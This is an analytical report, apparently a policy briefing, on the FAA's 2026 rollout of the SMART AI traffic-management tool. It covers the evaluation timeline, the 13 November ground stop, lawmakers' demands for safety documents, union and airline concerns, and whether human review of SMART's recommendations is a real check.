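|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 0 | The FAA starts using SMART for the Washington area's three main airports |
| 9 October | 18 | Lawmakers ask for a pause, and for answers by 19 October |
| 13 October | 22 | Democrats on the House transportation committee ask for an audit |
| 10 November | 50 | The FAA extends SMART to airspace managed by all 22 en route centres |
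| 13 November | 53 | A telecommunications failure halts departures nationwide |
| 24 November | 64 | House Democrats send more questions, with a deadline of 30 November |
| 20 December | 90 | The reported evaluation period would end |

*DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management* (Graham, 2026) covered SMART's launch. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) covered its expansion to the en route centres, which control traffic between airports.

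The lawmakers who wrote in October understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before deploying it more widely. If they were right, the agency expanded it with 40 days of the evaluation left. But this is the lawmakers' account of the plan, and the FAA may never have made expansion depend on the result. The agency may also see the November expansion as only one stage, since *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC* (Chemello, 2026) reported in September that full implementation was due by 2028. An auditor would need the written evaluation plan and the results available on 10 November to determine whether the FAA skipped a check of its own.

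Those results could have covered at most seven weeks of autumn around Washington, so they offered little evidence of how the tool would perform in Denver snow or Florida summer thunderstorms. Even the full 90 days would have ended before most of the winter.

The public descriptions also leave SMART's approved scope unclear. Before the launch, FLYING reported that the FAA would start with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, while later reports described a tool for Washington's airports. Both may be right if staff used SMART to reroute flights to and from those airports while the aircraft were at high altitude. A published operational domain would clarify where the tool is approved for use.

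### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the country. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m., according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, and the agency lifted the stop at 8:15. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began.

Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said the same evening that SMART had not caused the nationwide ground stop. He said it was not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers the traffic (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in old telecommunications equipment. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop*, 2026).

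Duffy ruled out SMART while the investigation was still open, which is normally too early. However, he argued that the systems are not connected, and if that is true, it does not depend on what investigators find later. A network diagram would strengthen his argument, because SMART presumably takes some data from FAA systems, and software that only reads data can still add load to a network. But the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said investigators had found no evidence of AI-related interference, and the timing alone is a poor reason to blame the tool.

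It would be more useful to know how SMART performed that afternoon. Duffy said that radar data had become inconsistent, and the disruption left airlines with aircraft and crews out of position. Forecasts based on faulty data could have misled the staff who restarted the traffic, or SMART could have helped them clear the backlog. The lawmakers asked in October how SMART performs with degraded data and during outages. A record of what it recommended on 13 November, and what staff did with those recommendations, would help answer their questions.

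### The FAA's case

The FAA argues first that SMART can do little by itself. Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI". The agency says its specialists validate the recommendations and controllers make the final decisions, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). A bad recommendation therefore has to get past at least one person before it affects a flight, and controllers would still separate the aircraft afterwards.

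Keeping the old arrangements also has drawbacks. The FAA says weather, capacity and other data sat in separate systems, so staff had to work from numerous screens and spreadsheets and reacted to bottlenecks instead of predicting them. If SMART helps them see an overloaded sector a few hours earlier, pausing it would remove a safety benefit as well as a convenience.

In its statement of 10 November, the FAA said SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights since September, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That adds up to 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons.

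Staff rerouted fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days. At its average rate from late 2021 to 2024, Washington National alone would have had almost 40,000 commercial flights in that time, so the reroutes were equivalent to fewer than one in 200 of them. This suggests that the FAA used the tool cautiously at first. It also means that the agency had little operational experience with the tool when it decided to use it nationwide.

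To judge the savings, an outsider would need to know how many of SMART's recommendations staff did not use. If SMART produced 200 and staff used 180, its advice was usually acceptable. If it produced 2,000 and staff used 180, they rejected most of them or had no time to consider them, and the average saving describes only the best tenth. An outsider would also need to know what the savings were measured against, because a flight can save ten minutes against its original plan while adding to the delay of others on its new route.

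To judge whether SMART is safe, it is more relevant to measure how often its forecast for a sector was too low, and by how many aircraft, than to measure time and fuel. Even perfect measurements of time and fuel would not show that SMART is safe.

### The case against the rollout

More than two dozen lawmakers sent the October letter, according to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026). They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They also asked why the FAA had picked Washington for a first trial.

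By 24 November the group that wrote the second letter, 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, had still not received "any substantive information" to prove that the FAA had validated SMART before expanding it, Ryan reported. They also called SMART "a largely untested system", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. The lawmakers were well placed to say what they had received, but they had no way to know what testing the FAA had done without the documents they were asking for.

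Don Beyer's changing position shows the limits of private assurance. Beyer, who represents a Virginia district near Washington National, demanded an immediate suspension on launch day. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that by 2 October a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries. A week later he joined the request for a pause. Bedford may have been entirely truthful, but their conversation produced no test report that others could check.

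The second letter also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the speed of deployment. The allegations are second-hand, and the FAA declined to comment to Reuters. The NTSB found that some staff of the Air Traffic Organization (ATO) feared retaliation in the years before the collision, which makes the reports worth investigating but does not confirm them. If staff are afraid to report SMART's mistakes, the tool will look better than it is.

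#### Controllers and airlines

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, says the FAA did not consult it on SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance. This complaint is about process and does not imply that the tool is flawed. But controllers know which sectors fill up fastest when storms close a route, and which plans look workable in a forecast but fail on the day. If the FAA did not ask them about hazards, its list may omit some that its engineers and traffic managers could not see.

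The FAA may also have been legally required to consult the unions. The October questions included whether it had met its bargaining obligations before the launch and what notice it had given the unions. A breach of those obligations would be a compliance failure even if SMART worked well.

Airlines supported the tool at first. In June, Chris Sununu, head of the trade group Airlines for America, said in the FAA's announcement that airlines were coordinating closely with the agency and called the programme "an encouraging step forward". Three days before the launch, however, Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026) relayed a Politico report that airlines could not get answers to basic questions, including whether they could opt out. *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool*, LampLighter's (2026) partial repost of Politico's article, says the confusion eased that week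 after officials described a more modest rollout.

The airlines worried partly for commercial reasons, since delays and reroutes cost them money. Their question about opting out also matters for safety. If a dispatcher can refuse a new route because the aircraft lacks the fuel for it or the weather there is worse than forecast, one more person can catch a mistake. It would help to know whether the FAA treats an airline's refusal as useful information or as an obstacle.

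### The operational questions

The letter published by the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez includes operational questions about how staff use SMART, as well as questions about who approved it and on what evidence. The table below covers the main operational questions.

| Question | Public | Asserted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff override SMART? | SMART makes recommendations, and staff choose whether to pass them on | Duffy: controllers remain in charge | Whether staff can still reject a recommendation after local managers accept it, and who records the decision |
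| What training did staff receive? | The launch and expansion dates | Lawmakers' sources: some staff had days' notice or none | Who had training, and whether it included bad recommendations |
| How much weight should staff give its advice? | The FAA describes SMART as a planning layer | The FAA: specialists validate the recommendations | Whether written instructions say when to follow the advice and when to depart from it |
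| What happens if SMART fails? | It works alongside existing systems | The FAA: it does not feed information directly into the control system | Whether traffic managers have practised planning without it |

The question about local managers matters because conditions can change after a plan is accepted. Suppose that at 2 p.m. a facility's manager accepts a plan to send extra flights through a sector at 5 p.m. At 4 p.m., the supervisor on duty learns that two controllers have gone home sick. A human approved the plan, but the supervisor now has better information than the manager had. If the supervisor needs an hour to get permission to change the plan, the override may come too late to help.

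The lawmakers also asked whether the FAA records accepted and overridden recommendations in its National Traffic Management Log or a similar system. Without such a record, auditors would have nothing to sample, and the FAA would struggle to show that its specialists check recommendations before approving them.

Short notice matters less for some staff than for others. A controller who only sees the resulting traffic may need little more than a briefing. A traffic manager who has to judge the forecasts needs to know where they tend to be wrong, and a few days would hardly be enough to learn that, especially given the research on automation bias.

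### The compliance questions

| Question | Public | Asserted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the FAA make an In-Service Decision? | The FAA put SMART into operation on 21 September | Airline officials, quoted by the lawmakers, doubted that it was ready to transform operations at once | Whether the acquisition route required a decision and, if so, who signed it |
| Is there a signed safety risk document? | The ATO's rules require safety risk management for changes to the airspace system | Lawmakers: no substantive proof of validation by 24 November | Whether the document exists, how it rates the risks and whether it covers all 22 centres |
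| Is SMART high-impact AI? | The White House memorandum presumes that AI in traffic control systems is | Duffy: it is "dumb AI" | Whether the department followed the required practices, or recorded a determination or waiver |
| Who oversees SMART independently? | AOV, which oversees the ATO, can demand records; House Democrats have asked for an outside audit | The FAA: its own specialists validate the recommendations | Whether AOV examined SMART, and whether an outside auditor will |
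| What would make the evaluation a success? | The reported savings on 180 flights | Lawmakers: the evaluation was to last 90 days | The pass marks, when the FAA set them and who judges the results |

Even a simple model, or "dumb AI", can be high-impact, because the memorandum's test is how staff use the output. The exemption for pilot projects might have covered the Washington trial, but a tool in use at all 22 en route centres is hard to describe as a small pilot. Any such exemption should have ended by 10 November.

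The Air Current reported that Bedford was leading SMART personally and saw it as central to the FAA's modernisation plans. As Administrator, he would also settle any dispute between AOV and the ATO about delaying the expansion, so independence is a weak point in AOV's oversight. AOV's staff may have examined SMART thoroughly, but an outsider would have good reason to want a second opinion.

The audit requested by House Democrats could provide an outside review of SMART. Larsen and André Carson, another senior Democrat on the committee, led the request, which was announced on 13 October in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. They asked the Government Accountability Office rather than the Transportation Department's inspector general. The inspector general can begin an audit without their request, and the NTSB has already recommended that the office examine safety management at every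 air traffic facility. That audit could include SMART.

### How far "a human decides" answers the compliance questions

Human review reduces the risk. A traffic manager often has hours to consider a recommendation, and supervisors can still restrict traffic if a sector starts to fill up. The FAA can therefore reasonably ask for less evidence about SMART than about a tool that separates aircraft. For the same reasons, the ATO may have rated the risks low enough to accept them itself, and the department may have determined that SMART is not high-impact.

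These would be reasonable arguments, but someone has to put them in writing and sign them. When the lawmakers ask who signed the safety risk document, replying that staff make the decisions offers a possible reason for a low risk rating but leaves unclear whether anyone rated the risk.

The reply also doesn't fully explain how staff would catch errors. Suppose a sector can handle 15 aircraft, SMART forecasts 14, and 18 arrive. SMART would not recommend a change, so the traffic manager would have nothing to reject. To notice the mistake in time, the manager would need a forecast from another source. The FAA says existing systems still run beside SMART, so managers may have one. "Specialists validate the recommendations" describes a real check if managers routinely compare the two forecasts, but if they look only at SMART's display, they are checking its advice against the same data and calculations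 that produced it.

Compliance staff should therefore verify the claim that "a human decides." They could check the records the October letter asks about and compare a sample of forecasts with the traffic that followed. If the results were good, the FAA's reply would help answer several of the compliance questions, but it would not show who approved the launch or whether that person had seen any test results.

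### What the missing documents can prove

The FAA may have done the work without publishing the documents, because internal safety documents can contain security details or a supplier's trade secrets. The FAA told Reuters that it would respond to the lawmakers directly, so it may have given answers that the public has not seen. The second letter came only from House Democrats, and a Republican administration may be slow to answer the opposition even if its files are complete.

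The delay is still mild evidence that the file is incomplete or embarrassing, though much too weak to support a finding. A signed safety document takes minutes to send, and 46 days passed between the two letters. The FAA could also have offered the lawmakers a confidential reading, or given them only the date and the signatory's office.

AOV, the inspector general or the Government Accountability Office could resolve most of the dispute without publishing any of the file, by confirming which documents exist and when officials signed them. The dates matter because a safety assessment is supposed to inform the decision to use a tool. A risk document signed before 21 September that covered only Washington would support the launch but not the expansion. The FAA could not have relied on a document signed after 10 November, however good, when it took SMART nationwide.
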